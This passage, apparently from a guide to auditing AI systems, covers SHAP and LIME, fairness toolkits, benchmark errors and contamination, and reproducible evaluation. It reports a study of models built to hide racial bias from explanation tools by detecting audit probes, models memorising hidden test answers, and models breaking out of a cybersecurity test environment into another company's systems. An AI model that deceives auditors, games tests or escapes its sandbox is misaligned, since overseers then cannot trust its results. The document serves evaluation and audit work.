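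A model might receive both postcode and ethnicity but use only postcode, in a city where each perfectly predicts the other. Its Shapley values depend on how the software fills in the inputs it withholds to measure each input's contribution. If the software uses values from random applicants, postcode gets all the credit. If it draws only on applicants who match the known inputs, postcode and ethnicity get half each. Both results are genuine Shapley values, but an auditor looking for racial discrimination would interpret them very differently.

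LIME instead makes many randomly altered copies of the case, gets the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Kaye and Dixon note that a second run on the same case gives a different explanation because the copies are random. Fixing the random seed would make the result reproducible, but no more accurate.

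SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both work as designed. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least $30,000 and considers nothing else, and an applicant earns $40,000. SHAP compares this applicant with all applicants. If 70% of them earn enough, it credits income with the whole rise from that 70% approval rate to the applicant's 100%. LIME tests whether small changes to the applicant's data would affect the decision. If its altered copies of the applicant all earn between $35,000 and $45,000, the model approves every one, so LIME gives income a weight of zero.

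Such conflicts also occur with real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and the data scientists in the study tended to settle conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Kaye and Dixon cite a separate survey in which many data scientists could not accurately say what SHAP values represented, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

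### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it describes what the model does. A loan officer who reads that missed payments counted most against an applicant will probably accept this, because a sensible loan officer would also have weighed them heavily. The officer's acceptance doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since the model may have relied on something else.

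Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that were designed to hide their bias from these two explanation tools. One model based its predictions for real defendants on race alone. LIME and SHAP test a model by sending it altered cases, many of which combine traits that no real person has. The model included a detector for these artificial cases and used a harmless input, instead of race, to make predictions for them. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless input. SHAP was harder to fool, but its explanations often did the same.

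This attack needs a dishonest developer, and most developers who use SHAP are probably just debugging their own models, where a rough guide is often enough. But an auditor can't assume the developer is honest, so comparing the model's decisions on real people who differ in race and little else would be a better test than asking for an explanation. Some researchers want high-stakes decisions to be made with models simple enough to read directly, such as a short points system, which would make either method unnecessary.

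### The tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore

*Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) followed up the 2023 review by comparing how three governments used their tools. Kaye concluded that tools need assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may not appear until people use the tools in context.

Canada requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose answers earn points. More points mean a higher risk level and stricter requirements. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) explains that officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, apparently without checking totals against later harm. They have also revised the questions and scoring several times since 2019, so totals from different versions may not be comparable.

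The official in charge acknowledged that the agencies' self-assessments vary in quality. IT departments completed many of the early assessments, often without staff who knew much about law or human rights. Immigration lawyers learned the most from a supplementary document, which revealed that travel history and country of origin affected how one system sorted applicants.

Chile's social security agency, SUSESO, has about 80 staff to decide around 200,000 medical claims a year. It bought one model to speed up claims and commissioned an audit of another, using bidding terms that required vendors to document bias. Kaye's article on Chile in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that evaluators scored both models using measures including the disparate impact ratio, also called the impact ratio. The project's manager, Rodrigo Moya, said the terms gave price too much weight, though they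 did make vendors analyse their systems' effects.

Moya also worried that people who wanted to automate the decisions entirely could cite a low bias score in support. But a model that wrongly refuses a third of the valid claims from every group would have a perfect ratio of 1.0. The ratio only compares groups, so it cannot show whether sick workers will get the money they are owed, which an agency needs to know before it removes the human from the decision.

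Singapore's AI Verify combines questions about a company's procedures with software that tests its models, for example by computing fairness measures and using SHAP to explain predictions. According to *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with Kaye, AI Verify at some point also incorporated the IBM toolkit that contains the disparate impact remover. Companies run the tests themselves, so the same firm chooses the model and settings and presents the result.

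### Do warnings in the documentation help?

Toolkit makers can fairly reply that they warned people about their tools' limits. IBM's guidance restricts AI Fairness 360 to certain problems, such as allocating loans or jobs among clearly defined groups. AI Verify's documentation says it does not guarantee that a system it tests "will be free from risks or biases". The OECD's Karine Perset told Andrews that her organisation agreed with the concerns in the 2023 review, but could not vet every tool in its catalogue and did not endorse any of them.

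Some governments passed the warnings on. Singapore's financial regulator wrote in 2020 that every fairness measure has limitations, and another document from the same project cautioned that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. Kaye told Andrews that the researchers did not know enough to say how much the project's reference to the four-fifths rule affected its results. Chile went further in its guidance, asking the agency buying a system, rather than the vendor, to determine which fairness measures were suitable. This is better than a disclaimer because someone has to consider whether a measure suits the use before seeing its results.

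Some toolkits are advertised in ways that conflict with their own warnings. *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024), from IMDA, the regulator behind AI Verify, presents the toolkit as helping businesses "demonstrate their deployment of responsible AI". A customer who sees that demonstration is unlikely to look up the disclaimer. The makers' defence holds when an expert user has been careless, but it does little to help an official or customer who sees only the score. Toolkits could protect those people better by withholding a pass mark when a group is too small, or by requiring the user to state which outcome is harmful.

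### Whether anyone corrected the tools

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count, and the evidence about individual tools is patchy. *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, an undated description by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, still lists SHAP among AI Verify's methods. Singapore has since added a voluntary starter kit for testing generative AI applications, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, but this does not fix the existing tool. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) records another round of text changes to Canada's questionnaire in spring 2025, though that tool was not among the seven.

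In December 2023, Chile withdrew the bidding terms that mentioned LIME, but only because a new procurement law required adjustments. It replaced them with optional guidance. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that many potential vendors, even large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) still lists the impact ratio among the common measures in a case study of India's fairness standard. It also describes an Indian tool in development that will combine several fairness measures into one score, which will have the same drawback as a single safety score.

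The biggest change has come from American law. The law firm NT Lakis reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with the employment discrimination statute, and that the federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own rules from 31 July. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC scheduled the withdrawal of its interpretive parts of the guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. These changes don't alter the code in fairness toolkits, so an assessor who finds a 0.8 pass mark in one should ask which law, if any, still supports it, and whether that law ever applied to the decision being assessed.

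## Inspecting public test datasets for errors and leaked answers

Unlike a fairness toolkit, which analyses data that the user supplies, a benchmark comes with its own questions and answer key, and either may contain mistakes. If the dataset is public, anyone can download it, check it for mistakes, correct the key and score a second model on the same questions. But publication also makes contamination, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, more likely, because AI companies train models on huge collections of web pages.

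Leaked items in a safety test make a model look safer than it is. If the 200 harmful requests in the running example have been online for two years, a model may have learned to refuse them while still answering similar requests. This can happen without the developer intending it.

It makes sense to start with the easier checks, such as reading a sample of items, having experts answer them, and looking for shortcuts, before trying to estimate how much of the dataset has leaked.

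### Reading and re-answering a sample

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends in its *Best Practice* guide that outside evaluators inspect test items by hand where possible. An evaluator can check 50 randomly drawn items in an afternoon. The first 50 in the file would be a poor sample, because many datasets are sorted by subject. Some faults can be spotted without expertise, such as an econometrics question in MMLU that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include.

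Subject experts should then answer the sample without seeing the key, because people easily persuade themselves that an answer already marked as correct is right. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) started with 2,108 newly written problems and discarded every one on which a second person, who had not seen the writer's answer, got a different result. Although the problems were elementary, only 1,419 remained after an initial review and this check.

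The harmful requests have no answer key, but experts can judge whether each one is actually harmful. If 20 of the 200 are innocent questions, such as how to dispose of old medicines, no answer to them could do harm. The model's 20 harmful answers then all came from the other 180 requests, so its rate of harmful answers is 11% instead of 10%.

### Error rates in two well-known benchmarks

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts judged in turn whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the answer key. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. After adjusting for subject size, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

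The errors were spread very unevenly across MMLU's subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about 30 of those had the wrong answer marked as correct, probably because software had misread the source textbook. In college chemistry, software had sometimes turned the end of a question into option A and dropped option D. The team released its annotations as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, and left MMLU's own answer key unchanged, so evaluators get the checked questions only if they choose MMLU-Redux.

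Removing the faulty virology questions moved one version of Llama 3.1 from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 questions were left. The leaders got 40 right and the models tied for fifth got 39. Faulty questions can't explain another reported change. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% on all 100 questions to 43% on the clean ones, which is possible only if at least 84 questions were faulty. The two scores probably came from different test runs.

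Humanity's Last Exam has a worse problem, probably partly because of how its makers chose questions. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed to answer it, and they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Models are marked wrong on nearly every question that has a wrong answer key, so this filter concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

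In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting an error. The organisers' final estimate across all subjects was 15.4%, based on a sample of 200. They also paid the public to report mistakes and promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

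Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs dealt with notation or missing assumptions, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures don't show that 73% of the answer keys were false. After the repairs, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Some of that gain may be artificial. The team used models' answers to help find suspect questions, so its corrections may favour answers that models already give.

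### Which score differences survive a 6% error rate?

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 60 of the keys are wrong, about the rate in MMLU. A model's reported score is then the sum of two counts:

reported score = right answers to the 940 sound questions + matches with the 60 wrong keys

The second count could be anything from 0 to 60. A model that is accurate on the subject will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, but one that memorised the published answers could match every wrong answer in it. The table shows the range of true performance consistent with each reported score.

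| Model | Reported score | Possible score on the 940 sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 96.8% to 100% |
| B | 94% | 93.6% to 100% |
| C | 90% | 89.4% to 95.7% |

A is certainly better than C on these sound questions because their ranges don't overlap, but B might be better than A, and C might be better than B. A gap of six points or less can't show which model knows more unless the assessor can rule out memorisation. Model A's 97% is also suspicious, because a perfect expert would score 94%. A must have given the wrong answer listed in the key on at least 30 questions.

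If neither model had seen the key, the damage would usually be much smaller. Two equally able models that each match the key on an average of half of 60 ambiguous questions by luck typically differ by about half a point, and by more than a point about one time in 20. This is in addition to the ordinary sampling error in any score. The best remedy is to find the 60 questions, remove them and score both models again.

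### Looking for shortcuts

A model can answer even a sound question correctly for the wrong reason. One easy check is to show the model only the answer options, without the question. If it does clearly better than guessing, the options themselves contain clues to the answer, perhaps because the correct one tends to be the longest.

The harmful requests may also allow a shortcut. If nearly all of them contain words like "bomb" or "steal", a model that refuses anything containing those words will score close to 0%, even if it can't recognise harmful requests worded differently. An assessor could rewrite some requests to avoid those words, and add harmless questions that include them, such as how to stop people stealing bicycles.

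Evaluators can change the names and numbers in a mathematics problem or add an irrelevant sentence. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends choosing these changes before scoring and reporting the model's results on both the original and changed versions. A clearly lower score on the changed version suggests the model learned the template rather than the reasoning.

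### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

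In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report.

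The 59.4% applies only to a subset of tasks that a strong model had struggled with. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the 362 tasks outside the subset may also contain flaws. If all 82 were impossible, no legitimate score could exceed 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's later release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so when given little more than the task's ID number. This is strong evidence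 of leakage, but OpenAI published only examples, and nobody can correct the scores without knowing the rate.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. The best model had passed 80.3% of all tasks. It had therefore failed 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some of those had tests so loose that an incomplete fix would pass. In others, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task did not state.

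### How answers reach a model

Test questions in the training data are only one source of contamination. Angulo and colleagues describe five routes:

1. **Direct:** the items themselves were in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
2. **Derivative:** the training data contained the documents from which someone wrote the items, such as published medical case reports.
3. **Temporal:** the model trained on data from after the event that it is supposed to predict.
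4. **Distributional:** the items are new but follow a pattern that was very common in training.
5. **Acquired:** the model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping a test set private blocks only the direct route. The acquired route is the hardest for a benchmark's makers to deal with, because it depends on what each model could reach during each run. Some coding tests have left the correct fix in the project's version history, where the model could look it up. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems, though investigators disagree about whether they reached an answer key there. Assessors therefore need to read the record of each run, and after a breakout they can't rely on that record alone.

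Few evaluators report on all this. In 41 evaluation documents, Angulo and colleagues' coders found none that addressed all five routes.

### Detecting contamination

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method detects every type of contamination. Each common method misses particular types.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Looks for long strings of words from the test in the training data | Reworded or translated items; needs access to the training data |
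| Canary string | The makers put a unique code in the test files, so that developers can filter them out and testers can ask a model to recite the code | Copies without the code; developers who don't filter |
| Recall probe | Asks the model to reproduce test items | Items that the model learned from but can't recite |
| Membership test | Compares the model's behaviour on test items and on similar items it has never seen | Small leaks; can raise false alarms if the two sets differ in style |
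| Fresh parallel test | Compares scores on the old test and on newly written items of the same kind | Leaks that don't raise the score; familiar patterns that help on both tests |

The best-known fresh parallel test is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2024 from newly written problems to match GSM8K. Lower scores on GSM1k would suggest leaked answers only if its problems were no harder, so they compared the two sets using human participants. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. The strongest models showed almost no drop, but this doesn't prove that they had never seen GSM8K, because they may have been able to solve such problems anyway.

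Membership tests are cheaper, but a negative result is often close to worthless. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest leak that a test is likely to find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items and e is the average gap between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real leak. With 200 items and a gap of 0.5, the smallest leak the test can reliably detect is 35% of the items. An assessor who tested the 200 harmful requests this way and found nothing could not rule out that 60 of them had leaked. Detecting a leak half as large would take four times as many items. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable for small samples, so they recommend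 simulating the planned test beforehand.

Detectors of leaked answers have performed poorly in practice. Zarzecki et al. (2026) tested them on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and only 201 of 335 results were correct, according to Shihab and colleagues. Access makes a large difference. The new detection method proposed in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) needed 50 to 100 items when it could use the probabilities that a model assigned to its words, but about 1,000 when it had neither the probabilities nor the correct answers. An outside auditor with ordinary customer access should ask the developer for the probabilities, or write new items if they are unavailable.

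### Keeping the test data secret

The other approach is to stop developers from seeing the test at all. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the programme accepts original, unpublished datasets from outside organisations and models that developers volunteer, and runs the tests in a closed environment. It will publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Sending models to the data also avoids a weakness of GSM1k, whose makers had to send their secret questions to AI companies' servers to test commercial models.

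AITE is still very small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. None of the tasks would help an auditor judge whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

The serious objection to secret test data is that outsiders can't find the mistakes. For example, the research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and keeps most of them private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrections and 12 removals. Outsiders could find the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it, but they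 have to rely on Epoch AI to find errors in FrontierMath's private problems.

Private test items are still better for important decisions, provided that someone independent of both the test's owner and the model's developer has checked them. An auditor can estimate a private test's error rate by having a few experts review a sample under a confidentiality agreement, but no one can undo a model's exposure to a public test.

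Some benchmarks compromise between publishing their questions and keeping them private. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if models mastered it. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set, so that a model that had merely learned the public questions would do worse on the private ones. LiveBench replaces items and adds new problems every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Its March and June scores therefore come from different questions, so anyone comparing two models has to run both on the same month's set.

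Researchers can also keep a dataset private until the first results are out. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this with questions about companies' annual reports, and compared models whose training data ended at different dates to look for leaks. But annual reports are usually public, so models may have trained on the source documents even if they never saw the questions.

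Partial release would work well for the running example. The assessor could publish 50 of the 200 requests, chosen at random, and keep the other 150 private. Critics could then judge the quality of the requests from a fair sample, and the assessor could compare results on the two sets to detect leaks. Suppose a later model gives one harmful answer to the 50 public requests and 19 to the 150 private ones. Its overall rate is again 10%, but its rate is 2% on the public requests and 13% on the private ones. A gap this large in favour of the public set would occur by chance alone only about 2% of the time, so the assessor should report the 13% and replace the public requests.

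## Running an evaluation so that others get the same result

Two evaluators can send the same 200 requests to the same model and report different rates of harmful answers. One might cut off every answer after 100 words, before the harmful part begins, while the other might add an instruction telling the model to be careful. Readers can't see these choices in the reported rates, and an evaluation involves dozens of them. A harness lets evaluators make these choices once, in code that others can run.

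### What a harness does

In the running example, a harness would go through six steps:

1. It loads the 200 requests from a file.
2. It builds a prompt from each request by adding any standing instructions, worked examples and the formatting that the model expects.
3. It sends the prompt to the model with settings such as the maximum length of an answer, and tries again if the connection fails.
4. It parses the reply to find the part that needs marking. On an exam question this may be a single letter, but here it is the whole answer.
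5. It passes that part to the scorer, here an LLM judge, and averages the marks.
6. It logs the prompts, answers, marks and settings.

Small decisions at any step can change the result. Suppose 40 of 200 requests time out and the harness marks the blank answers as harmless. If the model gives harmful answers to 10% of the other 160, the tool reports a rate of 8% (16 out of 200).

The best-known harnesses differ in how many of these decisions they leave to the user. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness has a default set-up for each benchmark but lets users change any part of it, as its maintainers' paper *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains. Two teams that both used it may therefore have run different tests. Stanford's HELM leaves fewer decisions to the user. Its MMLU leaderboard uses simple, standardised prompts and publishes every raw prompt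 and prediction, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are more like toolkits for building evaluations. Both include many public benchmarks and handle model queries, errors and logging, according to the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The evaluator still chooses the prompts, settings and scorer, and in Inspect any tools the model can use. Readers therefore learn less from the name of the harness than they do with HELM.

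### One exam, three scores

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA 65B, then the top model, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. A commenter in the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported* pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them. Hugging Face, which ran the ranking, investigated and described its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. It ran eight models through three programs meant to compute an MMLU score: the code from the benchmark's creators, HELM, and the version of lm-eval behind the ranking.

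| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under lm-eval and fell behind Falcon 40B. The weakest models scored higher, so adding a constant to every score would not have corrected the results.

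One exam question shows how this happened. It asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the right answer is A, that it damaged support for the American economic model. The prompts in the original code, HELM and lm-eval were almost the same. The first two began with a line naming the subject, but lm-eval's did not. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question, and only lm-eval put "Choices:" before the options.

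The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. HELM took the model's most probable output and checked whether it was the right letter. The old lm-eval compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the letters, a 30% probability to starting its answer with "The", and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a 50% probability to each word of an option once it has started on that option.

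| Option | Probability of the letter | Words in the option | Probability of the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 20% | 12 | 49 in a million |
| B | 15% | 11 | 73 in a million |
| C | 5% | 10 | 49 in a million |
| D | 5% | 8 | 195 in a million |

The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable letter. HELM marks it wrong, because the model writes "The". The old lm-eval also marks it wrong, but for a different reason: D wins because it is the shortest option and has fewer probabilities to multiply. (Evaluators can adjust for length, but that is another choice they need to report.)

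In practice, all three programs showed the model five worked examples first, which makes stray words like "The" less likely. HELM and the original code gave LLaMA 65B nearly the same score, so scoring the complete answers probably caused most of the gap. Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. The old lm-eval also handled spaces in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA models.

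Volunteers rewrote lm-eval's version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its models, but scores were still hard to reproduce. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, forum user win7785 reported running LLaMA 7B with the exact code version that Hugging Face had named and getting 35.6%, although the ranking had shown 38.3%.

### What an evaluator must record

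More recent measurements show that several other settings matter as much as the scoring rule. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed them one at a time. The model Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on the GSM8K mathematics problems when answers were limited to eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. The first score is clearly too low to take seriously, but the 51.55% it scored with a limit of 256 tokens is believable, even though the limit cut off 59% of its answers. An evaluator should therefore report how many answers reached the limit.

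Verma then kept one set of answers and changed only the rule for finding the final number in each. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and looking for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%. In another test, on 1,000 MMLU questions, scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five worked examples. That range comes from only five orders and one model, so it may not be typical.

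The table lists what the assessor in the running example should record and the mistakes a second team could make without that information. A container is a packaged copy of the software that a test runs in, and an inference engine is the program that runs the model.

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | The second team tests an updated model with the same name |
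| Complete prompt, including standing instructions | The second team leaves out a safety instruction and gets more harmful answers |
| Sampling settings, such as how randomly the model picks words | The second team gets more varied answers, and some are harmful |
| Tools | With web search, the model finds dangerous details that it could not recall |
| Time and token limits | A short limit cuts answers off before the harmful part |
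| Scorer version, including the judge's instructions | A better judge catches the answers with disclaimers, so the rate doubles to 20% although the model is the same |
| Container and inference engine | Different default settings change the answers |
| Raw outputs | Nobody can find the 20 harmful answers that the judge passed |

Most published results leave out much of this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results in 31 formats and checked which details each format supplied. With every format weighted equally, 100% of results gave the model's name, but only 23% gave the temperature (the setting for randomness) and 23% the token limit. Papers also often omit the inference engine. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) surveyed about 35,000 machine learning papers, of which 9,018 ran language models locally. Verma reports that among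 those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine anywhere.

The choice of engine can change scores substantially. Pape and colleagues ran five models on five engines and a reference program, using the same weights and prompts and the least random setting. One model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers. Ollama was an outlier, and without it the largest gap for that model would have been about 5 points. For three of the five models, GSM8K scores stayed within 0.4 points across all the engines. But in a safety test, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine, which is almost as much as the whole 10% in the running example.

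Naming the engine may not be enough either. *Attention to Detail* (2026) reports that changing settings within a single engine, vLLM, shifted accuracy by about as much as switching to a model of a different size. An assessor can save the container and the engine's configuration file instead of listing every such setting.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers because computers round numbers.

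The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. If it keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model does a huge number of additions for each token, and the rounding errors can change which token it picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" beat "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

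Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that the same request can get different answers at busy and quiet times, mainly because the number of other users' requests varies. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Many engineers had thought the order of the sums varied because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. This is mostly wrong, as the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave identical results.

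The lab asked one large model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, according to *The Unseen Variable*. After the lab replaced the code with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the SGLang engine, compared with 61.5% for the lab's first version. An outside assessor who tests a company's hosted model can't install such code, so the company would have to do it.

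Rounding can change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The exam has only 30 problems, so this amounts to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With a 32-bit format, the variation on AIME disappeared. This format needs more memory, so the team also wrote software that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

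Eliminating the variation makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. If the chat model gives 20 harmful answers in a deterministic run, it will give the same 20 every time, although an equally valid way of rounding might have produced 17 or 24. Deterministic runs are most useful for settling disputes, such as whether the model gave a particular answer. To estimate a rate, it is better to run the test several times and report the average and the spread.

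### How computing limits change agent scores

The computer running the test matters more for agents, which write programs, install software and try again over many steps. Chance alone can also change an agent's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

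Memory and processing power can also change the results, and repeated runs on the same machine won't reveal this. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which only the computing resources changed. When the test system shut down every task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the model's score hardly changed, probably because most of the attempts lost to these errors would have failed anyway. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit.

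Resources beyond three times the recommendation therefore prevented crashes and also let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. A strict limit favours agents that write efficient code, and a generous one favours agents that make full use of a powerful machine. Either can be a fair test, but their scores aren't comparable. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

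Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task and a higher level at which the system stops it. It advises choosing these levels so that scores at both are about the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method and gave every task a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

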